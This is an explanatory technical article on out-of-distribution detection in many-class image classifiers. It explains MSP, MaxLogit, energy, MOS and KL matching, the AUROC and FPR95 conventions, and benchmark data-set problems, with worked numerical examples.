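# KL matching and other class-distribution scores for out-of-distribution detection in classifiers with many classes

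## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it tested?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides whether an input belongs to any of the classes that a classifier learned in training. The classifier assigns every input to one class on a fixed list, which normally has no "none of these" option, so it mislabels inputs that belong to none of the classes. When a detector flags such an input, the surrounding system can withhold the label, pass the case to a person, or fall back on a cautious default.

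Many detectors use the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its classes. Class-distribution scores compare those probabilities with a reference, such as the uniform distribution or the class frequencies in the training data. KL matching is a class-distribution score that compares them with a typical prediction for each class.

ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs for training image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, including bagel but not donut. A classifier given a photograph of a donut must still divide all its probability among those classes, and it may assign much of it to bagel. Even a strong detector can miss this mistake. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) paired one with a large image model and set it to accept 95% of genuine ImageNet images, and the detector also accepted 84% of the paper's donut pictures.

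A classifier's label space is the set of K classes it can predict. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of these classes and OOD otherwise. The distinction depends on what the input shows, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background.

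### From logits to probabilities

A neural classifier first computes one unnormalised number per class, the logit. Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k on input x. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The result, p(x), is the predicted distribution. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3 between two logits becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1 between their probabilities.

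Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed classifiers' high confidence on nonsensical inputs to this steepness. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received 91% of the probability on average. Taken at face value, that figure is useless for judging how far to trust the label. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ones, and that difference is enough for a detector to use.

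Two quantities describe the shape of a predicted distribution. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the three-class prediction above has an entropy of 0.27 out of a possible 1.10. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 6.9.

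The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p || q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence KL(p || q) is zero only when the distributions p and q are equal. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q can change its value. For two classes with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p || q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37, while KL(q || p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log 5, or about 0.51. The gap widens as p becomes more lopsided. With p = (0.99, 0.01), the two values are about 0.64 and 1.61. The order matters because the first distribution weights each term. A class that is common under the first distribution but nearly impossible under the second adds a large penalty, while a class that is rare under the first adds little, whatever its probability under the second. Any score that uses KL divergence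 therefore has to fix which distribution comes first.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector has two parts. The score turns each input into a single number, and the threshold is the cut-off beyond which the detector flags the input as OOD. Three simple scores serve as the usual points of comparison:

- Maximum softmax probability: MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x)
- Maximum logit: MaxLogit(x) = max_k z_k(x)
- Energy: Energy(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k(x))

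Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP, which remains the standard baseline although it becomes less effective with many classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced MaxLogit and KL matching. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score.

All three are confidence scores in the form above. Higher means more in-distribution, and the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. Papers differ on the sign, which is easy to confuse for energy. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, then negate it to get their score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, keeps the minus sign and takes high energy as evidence that an input is OOD, which gives the same detector.

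Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which MaxLogit and energy retain. If we subtract 3 from each logit in the earlier example, 5, 2 and 1 become 2, −1 and −2. The probabilities do not change, so MSP stays at 93.6%, but MaxLogit falls from 5 to 2 and energy from 5.07 to 2.07. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects and animals, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energy scores were much further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11, which makes it easier to set a threshold between them.

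None of these scores requires changing the classifier. A detector that works on an already trained network without changing it is called post-hoc, and the network is called its backbone. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, divide post-hoc detectors into those that use only the backbone's final outputs, those that use its internal features (the numbers in the layer just before the logits), and those that keep a bank of features from the training images. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and KL matching use only the final outputs.

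### AUROC and the two kinds of FPR95

To test a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and check how well its score separates them. Accuracy is a poor measure when OOD inputs are rare, because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs the detector flags against the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has 50%.

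Suppose a test has 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs. Ranked from the lowest OOD score to the highest, they are 12 ID inputs, 2 OOD, 7 ID, 18 OOD, and 1 ID. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The first 2 OOD inputs each outrank 12 ID inputs, which makes 24 correctly ordered pairs. The other 18 each outrank 19, which makes 342 more. The AUROC is 366/400, or 91.5%.

AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, so most papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. FPR95 can mean two different measurements, depending on whether the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution examples count as positives.

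*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as the positives. Its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, the detector must catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs, so the threshold must be low enough to catch one of the two early OOD inputs. That threshold also flags 8 of the 20 ID inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

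Liu et al. and Bitterwolf et al. count ID inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, accepting the first 19 ID inputs also accepts 2 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. Both calculations use the same scores and give the same AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of positives.

A paper's date doesn't indicate whether it treats ID or OOD inputs as positives. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state their choice. They list the first version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, among the works that treat ID inputs as positives. Its successor, described by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *OpenOOD v1.5*, treats OOD inputs as positives,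 as the Hendrycks papers do. FPR95 values computed under different conventions cannot be compared.

The version that fixes ID acceptance is closer to what an operator can do, because operators have samples of ID data before deployment but no representative sample of everything else. But a threshold set on ID data can perform very unevenly across OOD sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with one threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The detector missed 4% of the images in one OOD set, 11% in another, and 51% in a set of house numbers, even though the AUROC on that last set was 90%.

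### The data sets

A test needs one data set to define the ID classes and at least one other to supply OOD inputs. The ID sets range from ten classes to tens of thousands. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and each set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Places365 has about 1.8 million training photographs of 365 kinds of scene. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The full ImageNet-21K has roughly 22,000 classes, and researchers often use a cleaned version, ImageNet-21K-P, which adds a separate validation split.

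The same dataset can be ID in one test and OOD in another. CIFAR-100 images, for instance, serve as OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Zhang and colleagues sort OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how closely they resemble the ID classes. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD.

ImageNet-1K covers so many kinds of things that its near-OOD and far-OOD test sets could not be separated by meaning. Instead, the sets on which existing detectors did worst were labeled near-OOD. Scores on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets are therefore lower partly because of how the group was defined.

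These are the five OOD sets in their ImageNet-1K test. The last column gives the share of images that do show an ImageNet-1K object. Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated this share by inspecting 400 random images from each set except NINCO.

| OOD set | Contents | Group | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes | near | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | near | none intended; every image checked |
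| iNaturalist | 10,000 images of 110 plant species | far | 2.5% |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern | far | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs | far | 4.9% |

The errors in SSB-hard and Textures are large enough to distort results. If the mislabelled images in SSB-hard score like ordinary ID images, a flawless detector would get an AUROC of only about 79% on the set, because it would order 58.4% of the pairs correctly and split the rest evenly. The errors can also lower the scores of better classifiers more. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and pole is an ImageNet-1K class. The stronger of two networks recognised the pole with high confidence, and this counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. The weaker one missed the pole, and this counted as a success. They created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects")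 to fix this problem, and for ImageNet-1K it is the more trustworthy of the two near-OOD sets.

The same problem is harder for ImageNet-21K, because few things fall outside its 22,000 classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues therefore built Species, a set of more than 700,000 images of plants, animals and other organisms, chosen to avoid every ImageNet-21K class.

Test results can also overstate a detector's performance when its designers fit its adjustable parts on the kind of OOD data used in the test. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector on the internal features of 11 ImageNet backbones, using half of the images in an OOD set, and tested it on the other half. The average AUROC was 98.9%. When they fitted the detector only on other OOD sets, the average fell to 91.7%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set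 did not inflate the results. MSP, MaxLogit and energy, in the forms given above, have no constants to fit.

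## Why is a classifier's confidence a worse detector when there are many classes?

MSP can detect OOD inputs because classifiers tend to be more confident on ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it works less well when a classifier has hundreds or thousands of classes, because many of those classes look alike. For example, given a clear photograph of a husky, a classifier with a single dog class can assign that class nearly all the probability, but one with separate classes for huskies, malamutes and other sled dogs may divide the probability among them. The highest probability is then low, and an MSP detector may flag the photograph as OOD even though husky is one of the classifier's classes.

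In their conference slides, Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a dilution of probability mass. Dilution can happen in two ways, and the difference matters a lot for detection. Thousands of dissimilar classes can each take a little probability from the top class, which happens on every input. Or a few similar classes can take a large part of it, which happens only on some inputs.

### A fall shared by all inputs does no harm

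Suppose the top logit is higher than every other logit by the same lead, a. The largest probability is then

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−a))

If the top class's logit is 8 higher than every other logit, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.997 with 10 classes, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.23 with 10,000. In all three cases, the top class is about 3,000 times as probable as any other class. MSP falls because the small probabilities of the other classes add up, reaching a total of 77% with 10,000 classes.

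This drop in MSP would make a threshold carried over from a ten-class classifier useless, but it would not change AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs. For example, an ID input with a lead of 8 has an MSP of 0.997 with 10 classes and 0.23 with 10,000, while an OOD input with a lead of 6 has MSPs of 0.978 and 0.04. The ID input ranks higher both times, because in this model a larger lead means a higher MSP for any given K. FPR95 doesn't change either, because researchers set its threshold separately for each classifier.

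Training also counteracts this dilution. To give the correct class 90% of the probability, a classifier needs a lead of 4.4 with 10 classes and 9.1 with 1,000. The usual training loss rewards a high probability for the correct class, so it pushes a network with more classes towards larger leads.

Adding classes can therefore harm MSP only if it lowers confidence on some inputs more than on others, as adding lookalike classes does. In the made-up example below, the classifier has about 1,000 classes, and every logit not listed is 3.

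| Input | Highest logits | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, one class for all sled dogs | 15 | 0.99 | 15 |
| Husky, three sled-dog classes | 15, 15, 15 | 0.33 | 15 |
| OOD object | 10 | 0.52 | 10 |

Splitting one class into three lowers the classifier's confidence on the husky from well above its confidence on the OOD object to below it. MaxLogit ranks the two inputs correctly both before and after the split. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) states more generally that softmax preserves the order of the classes for each input but can change how inputs rank against each other.

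The example favors MaxLogit because it gives the husky and the OOD object the same background logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that in real networks, ID images have a higher top logit on average and OOD images have higher logits for the remaining classes. MSP uses both differences, while MaxLogit uses only the first. MaxLogit's advantage therefore depends on how many ID inputs have other classes with logits close to the top one, and on how close those logits are.

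### Ambiguous inputs in real data

Some ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, often because they contain several objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used human annotations to pick out these images and found that ImageNet-1K classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID images. Confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%. The researchers' explanation is that these scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, while OOD detection requires determining whether any label is right.

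That criticism covers MaxLogit and energy as well as MSP, so reading the logits directly may reduce the problem but does not remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest why it may help in their work on street scenes, where a detector scores every pixel. Confidence dips at the edge between two objects because their classes share the probability, but the top logit can stay level. In one of their street-scene tests, with only 12 training classes, MaxLogit raised AUROC from MSP's 87.7% to 89.3%. In a second test, with real driving footage, it raised AUROC from 87.7% to 92.6%. These results suggest that splitting probability between classes can hurt MSP even when K is small.

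*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Detection was consistently better when the network had classified the ID images correctly. The gap varied widely between detectors and almost vanished for some that use the network's internal features. A classifier with more classes usually makes more mistakes, so this is another way K can affect detection.

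Networks also tend to predict some classes with low confidence and others with high confidence, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, which makes a single threshold for all classes crude. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead uses a separate threshold for each predicted class, and KL matching gives each class its own template.

### Does the number of classes affect MaxLogit?

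Adding a class to a classifier and leaving the rest alone lowers all the existing probabilities but doesn't change the existing logits. In this narrow sense, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that logits, being unnormalised, "are not affected by the number of classes". But MaxLogit tends to increase with the number of classes, K, because it is the largest of K logits.

In a toy model where each logit is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the logits carry no information about the class, but the largest one still tends to grow with the number of classes. Its expected value is about 1.5 with 10 classes, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Energy grows faster, from just under 3 with 10 classes to about 7.4 with 1,000.

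Adding classes raises the top logit more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, whereas an equal rise would be harmless. Suppose an OOD input has K logits of this kind, and an ID input has the same except that the logit of its true class is higher by 4 on average. Extra classes hardly change the ID input's top logit, which usually belongs to the true class already, but they give the OOD input more chances of a high logit. The AUROC of MaxLogit therefore falls from about 98% with 10 classes to about 85% with 1,000.

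MSP would do no worse than MaxLogit in this model. With 1,000 independent logits, the softmax denominator is nearly the same for every input, so the two scores rank the inputs almost identically. MaxLogit does better only when the logits have some structure, such as groups of similar classes whose logits rise together.

Real logits are neither independent nor normal, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but little about its size. MSP also does worse with more classes in trained networks. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) compares detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of the same design, using the same six OOD sets. From 10 classes to 100, the average AUROC of MSP falls by about 15 points, from 90.9% to 75.5%, while that of energy, which uses unnormalised logits, falls by about 12, from 91.9% to 79.6%. The comparison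 does not isolate K, since CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class and its networks have a test error of 24%, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10.

Morteza and Li also prove a result about the number of classes. It concerns their own score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), and does not cover MSP, MaxLogit or the ordinary energy score. GEM takes the energy formula and replaces each logit with minus half the squared distance from the input's features to the mean of that class, scaled by the spread of the features:

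GEM(x) = log Σ_k exp(−½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

Here x stands for the features, μ_k for the mean of class k and Σ⁻¹ for the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes the spread. The proof assumes that every class is equally common and follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. It also assumes that all class means lie at the same distance r from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, and that OOD inputs follow a Gaussian centred on the origin. Let D be the average of exp(GEM) over ID inputs minus its average over OOD inputs. Then

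D = A(0) − A(r) + (K − 1) (A(√2·r) − A(r))

A(γ) is the average amount that one class adds to exp(GEM) for inputs centred at distance γ from that class's mean, and it shrinks as γ grows. The class means are √2·r from each other but only r from the OOD centre. Each extra class therefore adds more to the scores of OOD inputs than to those of ID inputs, so D falls as K rises.

This result depends heavily on how the means are arranged. An OOD distribution in the middle of all the classes is closer to each class than the classes are to each other, but OOD data need not lie there.

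D is also a poor guide to detection errors. Morteza and Li simulated the model with 512 features, r = 10 and an identity covariance matrix, and found that the false positive rate rose as K went from 10 to 100. Under those settings A(γ) is proportional to exp(−γ²/4), so D shrinks by only about one part in a billion, far too little to explain the rise. A better explanation is that with more class means, an OOD input is more likely to be close to one of them by chance. The squared distance from an OOD input to the nearest class mean averages about 581 with 10 classes and about 562 with 100, compared with 512 from an ID input to its own class mean.

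### Training on 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes

A direct test should vary the number of classes, K, and keep the rest of the set-up as constant as possible. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, came close by training classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet-1K with 50 classes, 200 classes, and then in steps of 100 up to 1,000. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, natural scenes from SUN and Places, and images from Textures. Their version of FPR95 fixes ID acceptance at 95%.

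The experiment increased the number of classes from 50 to 1,000 in two designs. The first kept 700 training images per class, so the total grew from 35,000 to 700,000. The second kept the total at 35,000, so the number per class fell from 700 to 35. MSP became much worse in both. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 rose by 42.34 points in the first design, from 21.02% to 63.36%, and by 56.74 points in the second. The extra 14 points probably reflect having fewer training images per class.

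The FPR95 of MSP, averaged over the four OOD sets, rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. An equal fall in confidence on all images could not have caused this increase, because each classifier's threshold is set to keep 95% of ID images.

Adding classes at random, as this experiment did, increases both the number of lookalikes and the range of things the classes cover, so we can't tell which made detection worse. The backbone may also matter. Huang and Li used networks already trained on ImageNet-1K as feature extractors in all their experiments, and in the main ones they retrained only the last layer. If they did the same here, even the 50-class classifier had features learned from all 1,000 classes, and a network trained from scratch on 50 classes might be worse at detecting OOD images. Stray ID objects in the OOD sets are less of a concern for the iNaturalist results than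 for the Textures results.

The experiment also compared MSP only with the paper's own method, so it doesn't show how MaxLogit, energy or class-distribution scores such as KL matching would have changed with K.

### How MOS groups the classes

Huang and Li designed their method, MOS (minimum others score), to be less sensitive to the number of classes. It sorts the classes into a few groups of related concepts. By default these are eight broad ImageNet categories: animal, artifact, geological formation, fungus, natural object, person, plant and miscellaneous. Each group has its own softmax, which includes an extra class, "others", for everything outside the group.

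During training, a photograph of a husky carries the label "husky" in the animal group and the label "others" in the remaining seven. Every ID image thus serves as an example of an outsider for the groups it does not belong to, and the method needs no OOD training data. To score a new input, MOS finds the group with the lowest probability for "others":

S_MOS(x) = −min_g p_others^g(x)

A higher score means more in-distribution. Suppose the animal group assigns a husky photograph a probability of 0.33 for each of three sled-dog breeds and 0.01 for "others". The score is −0.01, close to the maximum of zero, and would be the same if one breed had all of the 0.99. An OOD image should get a high probability for "others" in every group. If the lowest of these eight probabilities is 0.9, the image's score is −0.9.

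This grouping keeps doubt about the breed separate from doubt about whether the object is familiar, and the number of groups stays small as K grows. In the first design of the class-count experiment, the FPR95 of MOS on iNaturalist rose by 4.76 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, against 42.34 for MSP. On Places, with the total number of training images fixed, the FPR95 of MOS rose by 38.73 points, while that of MSP rose by 73.57, from 14.45% to 88.02%.

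MOS requires training at least a new last layer with the group labels, so it is not a post-hoc detector. In the main experiment, its classification accuracy was 75.16%, compared with 75.20% for an ordinary classifier.

Huang and Li then kept all 1,000 classes and changed only the grouping. They grouped classes by the ImageNet taxonomy, by clustering those with similar features, or at random. The table gives the average FPR95 over the four OOD sets. On the same sets, an ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 76.96% with MSP and 71.03% with energy.

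| Number of groups | Taxonomy | Clustered features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 40.0% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| 36 | 42.3% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 225 | 67.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| 789 | 81.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

These results support the lookalike argument better than the class-count experiment does, because K is the same throughout them. When random grouping separates huskies from malamutes, the classifier is trained to label malamutes "others" in the husky's group. A husky that looks like a malamute then gets a high probability for "others" in its own group, and the original problem returns. With 789 groups, most classes are nearly alone in their groups, and MOS does worse than MSP however the groups were chosen. But random groups still beat MSP when there are only a few of them, so some of the benefit must come from training with an "others" class.

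### Networks trained on ImageNet-21K

To test a much larger label space, Hendrycks and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet-21K-P. The OOD images came from their Species data set, which covers 1,316 species from iNaturalist in ten groups such as fish, fungi and mammals. They discarded images that scored poorly on an automatic quality check, then paid workers to flag remaining images that were unclear or irrelevant. They tested three quite different architectures and took the ID scores from the ImageNet-21K-P validation images.

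| Network | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| TResNet-M (convolutional network) | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| ViT-B-16 (Vision Transformer) | 53.7% | 61.9% |
| Mixer-B-16 (MLP-Mixer) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

On average, MSP was barely better than chance. On amphibians, arachnids, fish, insects, mammals and mollusks, it was worse than chance, with an AUROC below 50% for all three networks. For example, the networks were usually more confident about an unknown fish than about an image from a class they had learned. Microorganisms were the easiest group to detect, with an AUROC of 69% to 76%.

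MaxLogit raised each network's average by about 8 points, to 62% or 63%, which is still weak. In the results Hendrycks and colleagues report, it beat MSP on every group with every network except in two cases, both on mammals, although they say that it beat MSP every time. On mammals, the Vision Transformer scored 47.5% with MaxLogit and 47.6% with MSP, and the MLP-Mixer scored 46.3% and 48.1%.

We would expect an AUROC below 50% if many ImageNet-21K images plausibly fit several classes and fewer Species images do. The classifier may also label unknown animals confidently because they closely resemble particular known ones. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of classes, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no results for a classifier with fewer classes on the same images.

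Their other tests suggest that the gap between the two scores does not simply grow with K. MaxLogit's advantage in average AUROC was 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, between 2 and 3 on ImageNet-1K and almost 10 on Places365, which has about a third as many classes as ImageNet-1K. The comparison is rough because the OOD sets differ between these tests and some consist of synthetic noise. The advantage was only about 3 points on the one Places365 test that used photographs of other scenes.

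Close relatives of the known classes remain hard to detect for networks with 1,000 classes, whichever score is used. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the ImageNet-1K validation set for mislabelled images that show nothing from its 1,000 classes. They found 655, of which 358 show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a different breed or a species of the same genus. They then paired eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors, including MSP, MaxLogit, energy and KL matching. When they set the detectors to accept 95% of ID images, the best pairing also accepted 64.4% of these OOD images.

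### When finer classes help

More classes can also improve detection, because a classifier learns only the differences that its labels require. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The three training classes were well separated, but the network's internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 53.7%.

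*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In its simplest model, each class is a Gaussian cloud of points and the classifier is linear. Training removes the classifier's sensitivity to every direction in which the class averages do not differ. K classes can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions, so adding a class can make a new kind of OOD input detectable. In a test with four artificial classes, the AUROC of MSP was 51% to 52% when the OOD points differed from the ID points only in directions that the classifier ignored, and 78% to 80% when they also differed in a direction that separated the classes.

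They then tested the effect of finer labels on dog breeds, keeping the number of classes at 100. One classifier had 100 separate breeds as its classes. The other had a single class containing all 100 breeds, plus 99 classes of other things. Both were tested on distinguishing photographs of those 100 breeds from photographs of 26 breeds that were in neither classifier's training data. MSP had an AUROC of 74.0% with separate breeds and 51.4% with merged ones, and energy had 76.2% and 52.2%.

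The classifier with 100 breeds did better because separate labels force the network to learn what distinguishes one breed from another, and a detector needs that knowledge to notice a new breed. Separate labels also hurt detection by spreading the probability over similar breeds, but that effect was much smaller here.

Another test used 20 classes of non-dog objects as OOD inputs. The AUROC of MSP was 95.2% for the classifier with separate breeds and 81.1% for the one with merged breeds. This comparison is less even, because the first classifier only had to tell the objects from dogs, while the second also had to tell them from 99 other kinds of thing. Still, a classifier whose classes all resemble one another can be very good at rejecting inputs that resemble none of them.

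## How does KL matching turn a prediction into a score?

KL matching flags an input when its predicted distribution differs from every distribution that the classifier typically gives to ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues developed it to check the intuitions that had led them to MaxLogit. They describe it in an appendix to the paper that introduced MaxLogit, which they posted in 2019 and published at ICML in 2022.

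If MSP makes errors because a classifier is usually less confident about some classes than others, a detector that accounts for each class's usual predictions should do better. KL matching accounts for them, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it performed about as well as MaxLogit. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because KL matching also uses all K probabilities where MSP uses one, and that could be why it is accurate.

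They still recommended MaxLogit, because KL matching needs a set of ID inputs to build its templates and MaxLogit needs none. KL matching also assumes that the classifier's outputs add up to one. Some classifiers score each class separately so that one photograph can have several labels, and MaxLogit works on those classifiers without modification. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2021 dissertation of co-author Steven Basart, gives KL matching more prominence by putting the results in the main text, and calls the general idea a "Typicality Score".

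### Building and using the templates

The first three steps build the templates, and an operator carries them out once:

1. Run the trained classifier on held-out ID inputs and record each predicted distribution.
2. Group the inputs by predicted class, meaning the class with the highest probability.
3. Average the predicted distributions within each group. The average for class k is its template, d_k.

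If the classifier assigns n_k of the held-out inputs to class k, the template is

d_k = (1/n_k) Σ_i p(x_i), summed over those n_k inputs

The last step scores a new input x. It computes the KL divergence from p(x) to each template and keeps the smallest:

S_KL(x) = min_k KL(p(x) || d_k)

The score is zero when the prediction equals one of the templates and rises as the prediction moves away from all of them. Unlike with MSP, MaxLogit and energy, higher scores indicate OOD inputs, so the detector flags inputs that score above the threshold.

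Step 2 needs no labels because it uses the class the classifier predicted, not the true class. The inputs must be ID, though, so someone still has to confirm where they came from. The choice of inputs also matters. Lee and Kang built their templates from training images and got somewhat lower accuracy than OpenOOD, which uses validation images.

Because the examples are grouped by predicted class, the husky group includes some malamutes that the classifier mistook for huskies and lacks some huskies that it mistook for malamutes. The husky template therefore describes the classifier's usual output when it picks husky, whether or not it is right. This suits out-of-distribution detection because the true class of a new input is unknown.

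Each template has K entries that add up to one. The entry for the template's own class, d_k(k), is the group's average MSP, which measures how confident the classifier usually is when it picks class k. The other entries show which classes the classifier usually confuses with k.

### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence separates the part that depends on the template from the part that doesn't:

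KL(p || d_k) = −Σ_j p_j log d_k(j) − H(p)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between p and d_k. It is the average of −log d_k(j) over all classes j, weighted by the probability that p assigns to each class. The term −log d_k(j) is small for classes with high probability in template k and large for classes with probability near zero.

The entropy H(p) is the same for every template, so we can take it outside the minimum:

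S_KL(x) = min_k [−Σ_j p_j(x) log d_k(j)] − H(p(x))

The score is the smallest cross-entropy from the prediction to any template, minus the prediction's entropy. A convenient way to compute it is to store the K × K table of penalties, multiply it by the predicted distribution, take the smallest result and subtract the entropy.

The entropy term makes the score lowest when a prediction matches a template exactly, including its uncertainty. Without this term, the score would be lowest when the prediction put all its probability on the template's most likely class, so the score would mostly reward confidence.

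A completely certain prediction shows this most clearly. Suppose the classifier puts all its probability on class j. The entropy is zero, and the score is the smallest of the charges for class j, or −log max_k d_k(j). The template with the largest entry for class j is normally its own, which gives

S_KL ≈ −log d_j(j)

This is exact whenever d_j(j) is above one half, because no other template can have an entry for j above one half. When the classifier picks another class, it gives class j a probability of at most one half.

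KL matching therefore gives a fully confident prediction a higher score when the classifier is usually less confident in that class. The score is 0.04 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) if the classifier's average confidence in the class is 0.96, and 0.60 nats if it is 0.55.

The formula also penalizes predictions that put probability on classes where the template is almost zero. If a prediction gives a class 0.40 and the template gives it 0.03, that class contributes 0.40 log(0.40/0.03), or 1.04 nats. If the template gives it 0.0001, the contribution is 3.32 nats.

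### An example with four classes

Suppose a classifier has four classes and KL matching has produced these made-up templates:

| Template | Husky | Malamute | Fire engine | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Malamute | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fire engine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Teapot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The classifier regularly confuses the two dog classes and predicts the other classes with high confidence. The next table shows the scores for four inputs, with the classes in the same order. The husky template is the nearest to all four. The small discrepancy in row C is due to rounding.

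| Input | Predicted distribution | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.40, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 0.55, 0.03, 0.40, 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.24, 0.24, 0.28, 0.24 | 2.28 | 1.38 | 0.90 |

The prediction for input A equals the husky template, so it scores zero even though the classifier gives husky only 55%. Input B has the same four probabilities in a different order. It splits its probability between husky and fire engine, which no template does. Its divergence is 0.96 from the husky template, 1.15 from malamute, 1.89 from fire engine and 2.96 from teapot. Nearly all of the 0.96 comes from the 40% it gives to fire engine.

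The classifier is very confident that input C is a husky, and C scores 0.50, well above A, which the classifier labels a husky with less confidence. On cross-entropy alone, C would look more ordinary than A, with 0.66 against 0.88. Subtracting the entropy reverses the order because the prediction for C has much lower entropy than the classifier's usual predictions for huskies.

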